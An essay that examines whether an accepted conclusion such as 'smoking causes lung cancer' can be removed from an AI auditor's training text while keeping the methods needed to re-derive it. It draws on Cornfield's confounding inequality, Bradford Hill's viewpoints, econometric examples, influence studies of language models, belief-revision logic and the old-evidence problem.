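A *confounder* is a factor that affects the disease and is also more common among exposed people, so it can make a harmless exposure look harmful. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied by calculating how common such a trait would have to be to explain the link.

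Assume that smoking has no effect at all and that the trait multiplies a person's risk by *k*. A share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have the trait. Smokers will then appear to have a relative risk of

$$RR = \frac{1 + p_1(k-1)}{1 + p_0(k-1)} < \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The inequality holds because multiplying the denominator by $p_1/p_0$ gives $p_1/p_0 + p_1(k-1)$, which is larger than the numerator since $p_1/p_0$ is larger than 1. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and the trait explains all of the difference, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers. It must also be absent from at least eight in nine non-smokers, since no more than 100% of smokers can have it. Even a trait that multiplies risk by 100 and is present in 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers would produce an apparent relative risk of only 7.7.

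This is a theorem, and it applies equally well to cholera. Anything that explained away Snow's ratio of 14 would have to be more than 14 times as common among the polluted company's customers. Yet teachers still tend to reach for tobacco. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces the argument through Fisher's hidden gene, and so does the online textbook chapter *Some history*. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) also starts from the ninefold risk before it moves to a newer measure, the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017:

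$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The E-value is the smallest relative risk that would have to link the confounder both to the exposure and to the disease, if the two links were equally strong. For a relative risk of 9 it is about 17.5.

A developer who deleted every document that mentions smoking and lung cancer would delete many explanations of a general result. These explanations would be lost only because the developer deleted whole documents, since the mathematics does not need the smoking example. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), for instance, credits the tobacco debate as the origin of the argument but develops it as a general method for reasoning about the probable strength of a confounder.

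The theorem does not establish whether a strong enough confounder exists. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had found or even suggested one, and an auditor can assess that kind of argument only if it knows roughly how strong real confounders tend to be. Some of the relevant data came from the tobacco dispute. The epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld compared the personalities of smokers and non-smokers, and the trait that differed most was very often feeling like smashing things for no good reason. Poole recounts in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers had it, a ratio of 2.6. The auditor could keep those counts, because nobody assumed C to collect them. It would also need similar counts for other exposures, which a developer can find without using tobacco data.

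### A convention that came from defending the conclusion

The method can also still reflect C after the example is removed. Epidemiologists commonly use ratios to judge whether an association is causal, and differences to judge how much it matters for public health. Poole traces this convention to a single 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues, and argues that each of that paper's reasons for preferring ratios is flawed.

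The choice between ratios and differences mattered because the two measures ranked smoking's effects differently. In one American study, lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 smokers each year and 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers, while coronary artery disease killed 879 and 516. The ratio is higher for lung cancer (about 10, compared with 1.7 for heart disease), but the difference is larger for heart disease (363 deaths per 100,000, compared with 94). Sceptics such as Joseph Berkson looked at the differences and objected that smoking could hardly cause so many diseases. Ratios made the association look specific to lung cancer, which helped the case for C.

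Poole shows that differences would have been just as useful for ruling out confounders. If a confounder explains the whole association, the difference in disease risk between smokers and non-smokers equals $p_1 - p_0$ multiplied by the confounder's effect on risk. That effect is less than 1, so $p_1 - p_0$ must be larger than the difference in disease risk. For bad temper in Lilienfeld's study, $p_1 - p_0$ is 0.012. The difference in the risk of dying from coronary disease over the 44 months of the American study was 0.013, so bad temper could not explain the association with heart disease. The test based on ratios could not show this, since 2.6 is larger than 1.7.

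Poole conjectures that this oversight delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. Poole also suspects that people would have noticed the flaws sooner if the paper had been wrong about smoking. Both suggestions are hard to test, but the algebra is sound, so people who were right about C picked up a poor habit while defending it. Gouda and Powles (2014), in *The science of epidemiology and the methods needed for public health assessments*, reviewed thirty textbooks and found that the purely epidemiological ones tend to give the highest rank to the measures that seem best for finding causes.

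Deleting smoking from those textbooks would leave the convention in place, so an auditor of C would measure the evidence on a scale that epidemiologists adopted partly because it suited C. The developer can address this by teaching both measures together with the proofs, which require no knowledge of tobacco. An auditor taught this way might well be more competent than one that inherited the convention.

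### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists know Hill's 1965 lecture mainly for nine viewpoints from which to ask whether an association is causal. Smoking appears under six of them. The lecture itself contains replacements for most of these:

| Viewpoint | Illustration from smoking | Other illustration in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Lung cancer deaths 9 to 10 times as frequent in smokers | Scrotal cancer deaths some 200 times as frequent in chimney sweeps |
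| Consistency | The same association in 36 inquiries of two different designs | None with a positive result from repeated studies |
| Specificity | Lung cancer raised far more than other causes of death | Nickel refiners with an excess of lung and nasal cancer only |
| Temporality | None | Whether a diet causes a disease or early disease changes the diet |
| Biological gradient | Death rate rises with the number of cigarettes a day | A hypothetical dusty workplace |
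| Plausibility | None | Chimney sweeps, whose cancer no biology of the time could explain |
| Coherence | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation | The cholera bacterium, isolated 30 years after Snow's work |
| Experiment | People giving up cigarettes, mentioned in passing | A nickel refinery that changed its processes |
| Analogy | None | Thalidomide and rubella in pregnancy |

The nickel refinery is a particularly good substitute because it gives a student something close to an experiment, with real numbers. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer and 11 of nasal cancer. The expected numbers at national rates were about one for lung cancer and a fraction of one for nasal cancer. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, before anyone recognised the hazard, and no man who started work after that year had developed nasal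 cancer.

Two rows need examples from elsewhere. For the gradient, a developer could use leukaemia among survivors of the atomic bombs, which was more frequent in people who had received more radiation. For consistency, the developer could use the studies in several countries that linked cot death to laying babies on their fronts. If a replacement example concerns cancer caused by work, nasal cancer would be safer than lung cancer, because modern studies of lung cancer at work usually adjust for smoking and a competent reader can guess why.

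Practice in weighing the nine viewpoints against one another is harder to replace. Hill considered none of them decisive or indispensable. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for still presenting them as a checklist, with no method for deciding when to tick a box or how to reach a verdict. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* restates them in terms of what would have happened to the same people without the exposure. That clarifies what "cause" means, but it doesn't settle how much weight a smooth dose-response gradient should carry when no mechanism is known. Kuhn's argument seems right about this part of the method, because people learn such weighing from cases.

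Smoking is an unusually good case for learning how to assess causality. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes how a seminal 40-page review by Cornfield and colleagues was useful for training doctoral students in Bern half a century later, because it took up the objections one by one. Berkson, for instance, had suggested that unusually healthy non-smokers had joined the long-term studies. If that explained the association, the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have drawn together as the studies went on, but the association grew stronger.

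Cholera can teach much of this. Snow had to use several kinds of evidence to argue against the theory that bad air spread the disease, and Hill notes that Robert Koch's later isolation of the bacterium would have put the matter almost beyond dispute. Cholera is better than smoking in one respect, because the confirmation came from outside epidemiology. But cholera is infectious and kills within days, whereas lung cancer takes decades to appear. An auditor that had practised only on cholera might well misjudge the problems that delay creates, so the developer would also want some slow diseases among the replacements.

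### Minimum wages and quarters of birth

Economics has two famous teaching examples whose conclusions economists have disputed, and in both cases the method outlived the dispute.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), David Card and Alan Krueger studied fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey. It fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed the same. The estimated effect of the increase is (21.0 − 20.4) − (21.2 − 23.3), or about 2.7 extra workers per restaurant. Many economists had expected a loss. The calculation assumes that without the increase, employment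 would have changed by the same amount in both states.

Suppose C is the claim that moderate minimum wages do not destroy jobs. In 2000, David Neumark and William Wascher challenged Card and Krueger's evidence for C with payroll records that showed the opposite result. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little effect on jobs. Both sides used difference-in-differences, so the method can't depend on accepting C.

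A cholera example could replace this one too. In 1852, between two epidemics, one London water company moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. In districts that only the other company supplied, cholera deaths rose 9%, from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In districts that both companies supplied, they fell 35%, from 3,905 to 2,547. A student can learn the arithmetic and the key assumption from these four numbers.

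The other case concerns *instrumental variables*. People with more schooling earn more, but perhaps only because they are more able or come from richer families. An *instrument* is something that changes how much schooling people get and affects their earnings in no other way. In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?* (1991), Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used American men's quarter of birth as the instrument. Children born early in the year started school older, and so reached the legal leaving age after less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about 0.11 fewer years of schooling and earned about 1.1% less a week. Dividing 1.1% by 0.11 gives a return of about 10% for each extra year of schooling.

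The weakness is that 0.11 years is a tiny difference. John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed in 1995 that when an instrument barely affects schooling, and especially when researchers split it into many instruments, the estimate is biased towards the result of the ordinary comparison the method was meant to improve on. They replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, which cannot affect anybody's schooling, and still got plausible-looking estimates of the return to schooling. Economists kept using instrumental variables but began to check routinely how strong their instruments were.

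Bound, Jaeger and Baker found this fault without knowing the true return to schooling. They only needed a case where they knew the right answer by construction, because random birthdays carry no information. An auditor can learn a good deal in the same way, by practising on artificial data that a developer has generated with a chosen effect. The auditor tries to recover that effect, and the exercise doesn't require any accepted conclusion.

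Auditors also need real cases, including some that went wrong, to learn which assumptions tend to fail in practice. Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman found in 2013 that American children born in winter are more likely to have teenage or unmarried mothers, a fact about American families that no simulation could have revealed. Quarter of birth may therefore be linked to earnings through family background as well as schooling, which would break the other assumption behind the method.

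### Calibrating a method on known results

Teachers use accepted results to explain methods, and researchers use them to decide how far to trust a method. If a method recovers ten results already known to be true, people have some reason to believe its answer to a new question. The withheld conclusion, C, may be one of those ten results.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Let θ be the method's reliability, the chance that it gives the right answer to a question of this kind. Before any tests, treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. If the method then gets all *n* of *n* independent tests right, its expected reliability is

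$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^n \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^n \, d\theta} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With ten successes, the expected reliability is 11/12, or about 0.92. Without C it is 10/11, or about 0.91, so removing C alone barely lowers it. But if eight of the other nine results depend on C, withholding C removes them too, leaving one test and an expected reliability of 2/3. If C was the only known result, no tests remain and the expected reliability is 1/2.

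If the method is equally reliable whether C is true or false, its endorsement in an audit favours C by a factor of *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the expected reliability. The factor is 11 with all ten results, 10 without C, 2 with only one result, and 1 with none, which is no better than a coin toss.

The 11/12 figure assumes that C is true, so it doesn't show that keeping C makes the auditor more reliable. If C is false, the method that "recovered" all ten results was right nine times and wrong once, and its expected reliability is 10/12. If the eight dependents are false too, it was right once in ten tests, and the figure is 2/12. An auditor that counts C among its successes is assuming part of what it is supposed to check. When the withheld figure is much lower than the full one, at least some of the gap is confidence that was unjustified before C was settled.

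Epidemiology has a fairly good supply of independent test cases. Hill's lecture alone includes five results that do not depend on smoking causing lung cancer: cholera, the chimney sweeps, the nickel refiners, rubella and thalidomide. A method that recovered all five would have an expected reliability of 6/7 and a factor of 6. These figures are generous because textbooks select for successes. A fair set of tests would also include failures. For example, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protects women's hearts, but a large randomised trial contradicted them in 2002.

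The calculation also applies only to the parts of a method that rest on a track record. The judgement that no strong enough confounder exists needs calibrating, but Cornfield's inequality does not, because it has a proof.

### What language models learn procedures from

The discussion so far has been about what people need. A language model might learn methods so differently from people that an example matters much more or much less to it. The most direct evidence comes from Ruis and colleagues, who found that models draw on different documents for procedures than for facts, which seemed encouraging.

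Researchers asked each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. For each question, they ranked passages from the training text by *influence*, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if its training had not included that passage. Measuring this directly would have meant retraining the model millions of times, so they approximated it mathematically. To check the method, they removed the most influential examples from a smaller, later stage of training and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

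The 500 most influential passages often contained the answers to the factual questions. They contained the answers to only 7.4% of the reasoning questions for the smaller model and to none for the larger, although some of those answers did appear in the wider sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, for example, the researchers found the answer to a step in passages outside the top 500. Passages that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger.

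Further results bear on whether a developer can replace an exemplar. A passage that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, whereas the models drew on separate passages for most factual questions. The models also relied less on any individual passage for reasoning than for facts. If odds ratios work like slopes, losing the passages that teach them through smoking should do little harm, provided that plenty of others teach them through other diseases. But passages about slopes would be a poor substitute for passages about odds ratios, because the models showed no such overlap between different types of reasoning.

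The study is less informative about textbooks that contain both a method and C. A passage that explains odds ratios using smoking and lung cancer could influence a model's answers about odds ratios and about the cause of lung cancer. Ruis and colleagues scored whole passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could not have separated the two influences. Their result means that a model can learn a procedure without relying on passages that contain the answer to the question at hand, but not that it can learn the procedure from a passage that also contains C without learning C too.

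The tasks were also easy. A slope has a formula that any two points can illustrate, so calculating one is more like conjugating a verb than weighing Hill's viewpoints. The researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for inductive reasoning, the kind that epidemiologists mostly do. They also examined only a sample of the training text and concede that rare but highly influential passages could lie outside it, although they give good reasons to doubt this.

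Other researchers have tried teaching procedures that contain no facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by explicit algorithms and found that particular types of sequence improved particular reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data of this kind before ordinary text, to reduce what it calls "knowledge-reasoning entanglement", and reports better results on language, code and mathematics. Because the models were still trained on ordinary text afterwards, this method supplements exemplars from the world, but it offers a way to strengthen the mechanical skills that need no accepted conclusion.

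A more telling experiment would train one model without the passages that teach odds ratios through smoking, and a comparison model without an equal number of passages that teach them through other diseases. If both models did equally well on new case-control studies, smoking would be a replaceable example. If the model trained without the smoking passages did worse, the developer would know that the remaining passages had not made up for them, and could add better replacements, perhaps by rewriting the deleted passages around cholera or nickel.

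## Whether one belief can be subtracted from the rest

Rewriting passages around cholera only helps if the developer knows which passages to rewrite. Under premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, everything that relies on C must be removed along with C. Logicians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s. They ask what a person must give up to stop believing one particular thing, and logic alone usually allows several answers.

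### Giving up a belief that other beliefs imply

Suppose a person believes *e*, that smokers die of lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, and "if *e* then *c*", that a difference this large means smoking causes the disease. Together these imply *c*, that smoking causes lung cancer. If the person gives up *c* but keeps the other two beliefs, those two still imply *c*. The person must also give up at least one of them, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

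Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how it works. A person's *belief set* contains everything the person believes and everything that follows from it. *Contraction* removes a belief so that what remains does not imply it. Contracting by *c* starts with the *remainders*, which are the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply *c*. If *e* and *c* are the only statements in play, there are two remainders. One keeps *e*, and the other keeps "*e* if and only if *c*", which includes "if *e* then *c*". A *selection function* then picks the remainder most worth keeping. If both are equally worth keeping, the person keeps only what the two remainders have in common. Here that is just "if *c* then *e*",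 so the person loses both the death rates and the inference.

The choices multiply when several arguments support a belief. A *kernel* is a minimal set of premises that implies the belief, and contraction has to remove at least one premise from every kernel. If three separate arguments imply *c*, each with two premises, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to drop one premise from each.

Gärdenfors proposed choosing by *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and explanation. Write *p* < *q* when *q* is more entrenched than *p*. Contraction by *c* then keeps a belief *q* only if

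$$c < (c \text{ or } q)$$

So *e* survives if "*c* or *e*" outranks *c*. The inference from *e* to *c* survives if "if *e* then *c*" outranks *c*, because adding "*c* or" to it doesn't change its meaning. But *c* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "*c* or *e*" and "if *e* then *c*", and under the rules of entrenchment a conjunction has the same rank as its lowest-ranked part, so at least one of the two ties with *c* and the corresponding belief is lost.

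This makes the choice precise, but the ranking has to come from outside logic. Gärdenfors thought people should generally keep laws of nature and give up single facts, because laws explain more. For an audit this seems backwards, because the more general claim, "If *e* then *c*", is where the field may have gone wrong, while the death rates are what the auditor most needs. A developer should rank beliefs by how well supported they would be if nobody had accepted C.

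### Recovery and Cleopatra's children

AGM also requires *recovery*, which means that if a person gives up a belief and later adds it back, all their original beliefs return. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which Gärdenfors considers this requirement reasonable. It fits some cases well. For example, someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, regains all their original beliefs.

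The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a leading critic of recovery, gives this counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she had a child. The reader should now believe that she had a child. Recovery also requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, but the reader has no reason to believe that.

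The problem arises because recovery requires the contracted set to keep "if *c* then *q*" for every belief *q* in the original set, where *c* is the belief removed. The reader of the novel therefore still holds "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and on learning from the reliable source that she had a child, the reader must again conclude that she had both.

An auditor left with conditionals of this kind would be a poor judge. Suppose it works out from the death rates that smoking causes lung cancer. If it also holds "if smoking causes lung cancer, it kills exactly this many people a year", it will recover the field's number without checking it, along with any other mistakes the field built on C. Withholding should therefore remove these conditionals too. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) defends recovery under its own reading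 of contraction, but accepts that recovery is doubtful when contraction is an actual change of belief, which is the case that matters here.

Dropping recovery causes other problems. The best-known alternative, *severe withdrawal*, keeps *q* only if *q* is more entrenched than *c*. As a result, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* could not always give up one belief and keep the other. A developer trying to remove a belief about smoking could hardly accept a procedure that might also remove one about Shakespeare. According to *Latent Belief Theory and Belief Dependencies* (2015), nobody had successfully amended recovery for belief sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the problem as open.

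### The same beliefs, written down differently

A belief set is infinite because it includes every logical consequence of the beliefs in it. A *belief base* lists only the beliefs a person holds independently, and the person's other beliefs follow from those. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes belief bases as finite and easier to compute with. They also avoid the Cleopatra problem, in which giving up a belief and then adding it back restores the more specific beliefs that were lost with it. If a belief base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a child" removes both, and adding it back restores neither.

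But the result depends on how the list of beliefs is written. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their lists imply the same things. Yet when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, and Bob expects her not to.

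Textbooks can differ in the same way. One might state C and, separately, that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. Another might state C and add that smokers die of it more often if and only if smoking causes it. The two books imply the same things, but if a developer deletes C from both, only the first still implies that smokers die of lung cancer more often.

Training text is more like a belief base than a belief set, since it is a finite collection of statements that people chose to write down. The developer can therefore rewrite the second textbook to resemble the first before deleting anything. This means that what must be deleted along with C depends partly on wording, although premise 3 treats it as fixed. To do the rewriting, the developer must know which statements have support of their own, and this is often unclear from the text. Rewriting would also be harder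 inside a trained model, which may already have combined the statements.

### Evidence that only makes the conclusion probable

Few epidemiologists would agree with the person in the first example that a tenfold difference in death rates guarantees a cause, because something like Fisher's hidden gene is always possible. The death rates make C probable but don't imply it. If a belief base lists the rates and C separately, contraction removes C and keeps the rates.

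A competent auditor that sees those rates may then reach C again. Say it starts by giving C a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and reads two independent studies that each favour C by a factor of 9. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 9 \times 9 = 20.25$$

which is a probability of about 95%.

Whether re-deriving C counts as a failure depends on why someone removed it. Yang lists privacy, copyright and safety as the usual reasons for making a model forget something. A developer who removes a home address or a recipe for a poison wants nobody to get it from the model by any route, so re-derivation defeats the purpose. People running an audit withhold C to see whether the auditor will re-derive it. The auditor must be able to do so, because one that could never reach C would reject it whether or not it was true.

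The difficulty is that an auditor may also reach C because the developer failed to remove it. Compare the auditor above with one that retained enough of the field's opinion to start at odds of 25 to 1. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | C properly withheld | C partly retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the studies | 20% | 96% |
| After reading the two studies | 95% | over 99.9% |
| After reading two studies with the opposite result | 0.3% | 24% |

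Both auditors endorse C after reading the real studies, so the verdict alone cannot distinguish an auditor that re-derived C from one in which the removal of C failed. Their answers differ before they read any studies, and also after they read reversed studies, each of which counts against C by a factor of 9. An auditor that had decided to follow the field regardless of the evidence would be even easier to spot, because its answer would hardly change.

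A high starting probability does not prove leakage, however, because it could come from the auditor's other knowledge. An auditor that knows soot gives chimney sweeps cancer, for example, might reasonably suspect other kinds of smoke. The developer has to judge whether such knowledge could justify a figure as high as 96%. The comparison also requires that the auditor did not learn the studies during training. If it did, its probability before seeing them cannot be measured, so a developer who wants to run this test should keep the main studies out of training and supply them at the audit.

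### Old evidence, the same problem in reverse

Philosophers of science have tried for decades to subtract evidence from a body of beliefs while keeping everything else, so they can measure how strongly the evidence supports a theory. The developer of an auditor wants to subtract the conclusion instead, but has the same problem of working out what beliefs would remain.

Their standard case is Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun, the *perihelion*, slowly moves around the Sun, and it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it. Physicists took this as strong evidence for the new theory. But as Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out, the usual way of calculating support says that it was no evidence at all. For a theory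 *T* and evidence *e*, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(T \mid e) = P(T) \times \frac{P(e \mid T)}{P(e)}$$

If everyone is already certain of *e*, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both 1, and learning *e* leaves the probability of *T* unchanged. If physicists were instead 99% sure of the extra movement, the fraction could be at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so learning *e* could raise the probability of *T* only slightly.

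The philosopher Colin Howson proposed subtracting *e* from what the scientist knows and asking how much learning *e* would then raise the scientist's confidence in *T*. This works well for coins. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, the relevant probability is the one we would have assigned to that result before the tosses, which is 3/8 for a fair coin.

The Mercury case has no such obvious moment before the evidence. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the extra movement in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a noticeably higher value around 1890. Both had cut an infinite series short without proving that this was safe, so the effect might have been a mathematical error. In 1912, Eric Doolittle got almost the same value as Newcomb by a different method. Glymour concludes that there is no single degree of belief to go back to. The degree chosen determines how much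 the evidence *e* supports the theory *T*. If *T* implies *e*, a physicist who would otherwise have given *e* a probability of 1/2 should double the probability of *T* on learning *e*, and one who would have given it 1/100 should multiply the probability of *T* by 100. A developer who trains an auditor only on old text faces a similar choice of date.

Charles Chihara raised a more basic objection, which Sprenger reports in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014). If the scientist's beliefs include all their logical consequences, deleting *e* alone achieves nothing, because they also include "*e*, and snow is white", which entails *e*. The scientist has to delete other beliefs too, and contraction does not settle which ones. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, likewise doubts that imagining oneself without *e* fixes a unique set of probabilities. Adam Elga finds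 a related difficulty when people try to set aside their own view of a disputed question.

Howson replied in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) that such objections are "easily dissolved". He was partly right. Maher (1996) points out that we may know that *e* supports *T* without knowing exactly what we would have believed without *e*, because *e* could support *T* on every reasonable answer. Similarly, if every sensible way of removing C leaves an auditor that reaches the same verdict, it doesn't matter much which one the developer chose. The developer could check this by building several auditors, each with C removed in a different way.

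Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, raises a further objection that is more troubling for an audit, which is that without *e*, nobody might have thought of *T*. Similarly, an auditor that has never encountered C may not consider it. To repair this, Maher suggests imagining a person who lacks *e* but still has opinions about how probable *e* and *T* are. The equivalent for an audit is to give the auditor a list of hypotheses that includes C, without indicating that anyone accepts it.

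Maher also describes a successful novelist, Mr Schreiber, who takes his popularity as evidence that his work is important. Schreiber knows that unpopular novelists like to think the public has terrible taste. He also knows that if his own books had not sold, he would have thought so too and would not have counted popularity in a book's favour. Taking away his belief that he is popular would therefore also give him a worse way of judging books.

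Something similar could happen to an auditor. If a developer removes every mention of smoking's harms, the remaining text describes a very common habit with no reported harm. A model trained on that text could reasonably infer that smoking is safe, because someone would have noticed if it weren't. It would then start well below 20%, and the developer would have replaced one bias with another. It would be safer to also remove much of the casual text about smoking, so that the missing mentions of harm are less conspicuous.

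### Asking what each hypothesis predicts

Howson eventually abandoned the subtraction. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) concedes that old evidence is sometimes "too entangled" with other beliefs to extract cleanly, and adds that a theory about a person's actual beliefs cannot consistently let them pretend not to know something. Howson instead asks how probable each theory makes the evidence, not what anyone would believe. Mercury's observed extra movement was 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5 (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity predicts 43. The older theory predicts none, so the observation misses its prediction by nine times the stated error. The ratio between the two probabilities is enormous, and calculating it does not require anyone to pretend not to know about Mercury's movement.

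Climenhaga similarly reads probabilities as degrees to which evidence supports a claim, regardless of who believes it. But in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) find little consensus among philosophers on any solution, and offer another.

If Howson is right, a developer might not need to withhold C. The auditor could know C and still calculate how probable the data would be if C were true and if it were false. That should work when the hypotheses make definite predictions, as they do for Mercury, but it is much less promising for smoking. The probability of the death rates if smoking is harmless depends on how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be. That is a matter of judgement, and an auditor that has absorbed the field's confidence in C may judge every confounder implausible. Howson's calculation also used only one serious rival to general relativity. An auditor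 usually has to think of the rivals itself, and knowing the accepted answer could make it stop looking too soon.

### Yang's forget-closure

Language models give the subtraction problem a practical form. In the test that Yang proposes, of whether a model can rediscover a known result *T*, the developer would first remove the forget-closure of *T*, which has five components:

1. direct statements of *T*, including proofs and code
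2. paraphrases
3. intermediate results that entail *T*
4. longer chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct *T*
5. *same-answer sets*, which are different formulations that lead to the same output.

The developer would then check that the removal had worked. Yang suggests asking the model about paraphrases and indirect routes, looking for traces of *T* in its internal states, and trying to recover *T* with prompts or a little extra training. In the re-derivation trial that follows, the model gets a set of permitted axioms and tools and has to produce *T* in a form that an external checker can verify. One pilot would use a moderately difficult theorem and check the proof with a program. Another would use the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string of letters in a longer text, and test the model's program on hidden cases. Yang ran neither pilot and describes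 the contribution as "conceptual and methodological, not empirical".

The proposal is coherent in mathematics, but only because Yang does not remove everything that implies *T*. The permitted axioms must imply *T*, or no model could prove it. By AGM's standard the removal has failed, because what remains still implies *T*. The test depends on where the developer draws the line between a permitted axiom and a forbidden intermediate result. If a lemma one step away from *T* is permitted, the test is trivial.

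An auditor can't derive an empirical conclusion from axioms and has to start from data. The third and fourth components could easily remove that data, because the death rates of smokers and Cornfield's limit on confounders together form a chain of reasoning that leads towards C.

Yang's measures would also need changing for an audit. Checks for indirect leakage would penalise an auditor for reasoning well from the evidence, unless the developer ran them before supplying it. And Yang would check for damage using unrelated questions, which could easily miss a loss of skill in epidemiology.

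### What an audit should remove and keep

The ratio used earlier for an auditor's endorsement can also separate evidence for C from leakage. For any item *x* in the training text, with F again standing for the fact that the field accepts C, calculate

$$\frac{P(x \mid F, C)}{P(x \mid F, \text{not } C)}$$

Governments print health warnings on cigarette packets because experts accept C. Once experts accept C, the warning will appear whether or not C is true, so the ratio is about 1 and the auditor loses no evidence if the warning is removed. The auditor does need a count of deaths among smokers. Even with every expert accepting C, that count would probably be lower if C were false, so its ratio is far from 1.

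Applied to Yang's five components, this gives the following division:

| Component | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | "Smoking causes lung cancer" as an accepted fact | C as one hypothesis among several |
| Paraphrases | Health warnings, "tobacco is a carcinogen" | Nothing |
| Intermediate results | Estimates of the deaths that smoking causes, which assume C | Death rates of smokers and non-smokers |
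| Chains of reasoning | Worked arguments that end by announcing C | The data and general methods those arguments use |
| Same-answer sets | Quiz questions whose answer key says "smoking" | Open questions about what causes lung cancer |

The ratio shows whether losing an item would hurt, but not whether keeping it would reveal C. A table of death rates can have a large ratio but a title that reveals C, such as "The toll of tobacco", which the developer can change. A review that weighs the evidence objection by objection, like the one by Cornfield and colleagues, takes more work to edit because its verdict affects how it describes the studies. But the counts and the algebra can still be separated from the verdict.

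Belief in C is hardest to subtract when it is part of the observation itself, as with the death certificates from doctors who looked harder for lung cancer in smokers. If the developer cannot estimate even an upper limit on the bias, premise 3 holds, and the developer has to choose between an auditor that might detect the field's opinion and one that lacks the evidence.

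## Setting aside a whole cluster of beliefs: ethics and consciousness

Believing C led the doctors to distort one kind of entry on the death certificates, but an accepted moral view can affect nearly everything a person would use to check it, including whose judgement they trust. Philosophers who study disagreement have asked how much of an outlook a person can set aside and still judge anything. Many of them think people should set aside their own reasoning on a question when someone equally competent disagrees.

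### Judging a judge without using the disputed view

Two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The first friend could reason that because the answer is $43, the other must have made a mistake, and so dismiss the disagreement. A novice could dismiss every expert in a field in the same way. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, rules out this reasoning with a principle called *Independence*. Under this principle, people deciding how far to trust someone else's belief about a claim P should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about P.

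An auditor that never learned C from the field satisfies something like this principle automatically. But it is unclear how much "reasoning" covers. Suppose the first friend knows that the other often makes mistakes with 7s, and that today's bill contains three of them. That is a fair reason to discount the $45, and it comes from the same figures the first friend used to calculate the $43. If the first friend had to set aside the figures as well as the calculation, they would lose that reason.

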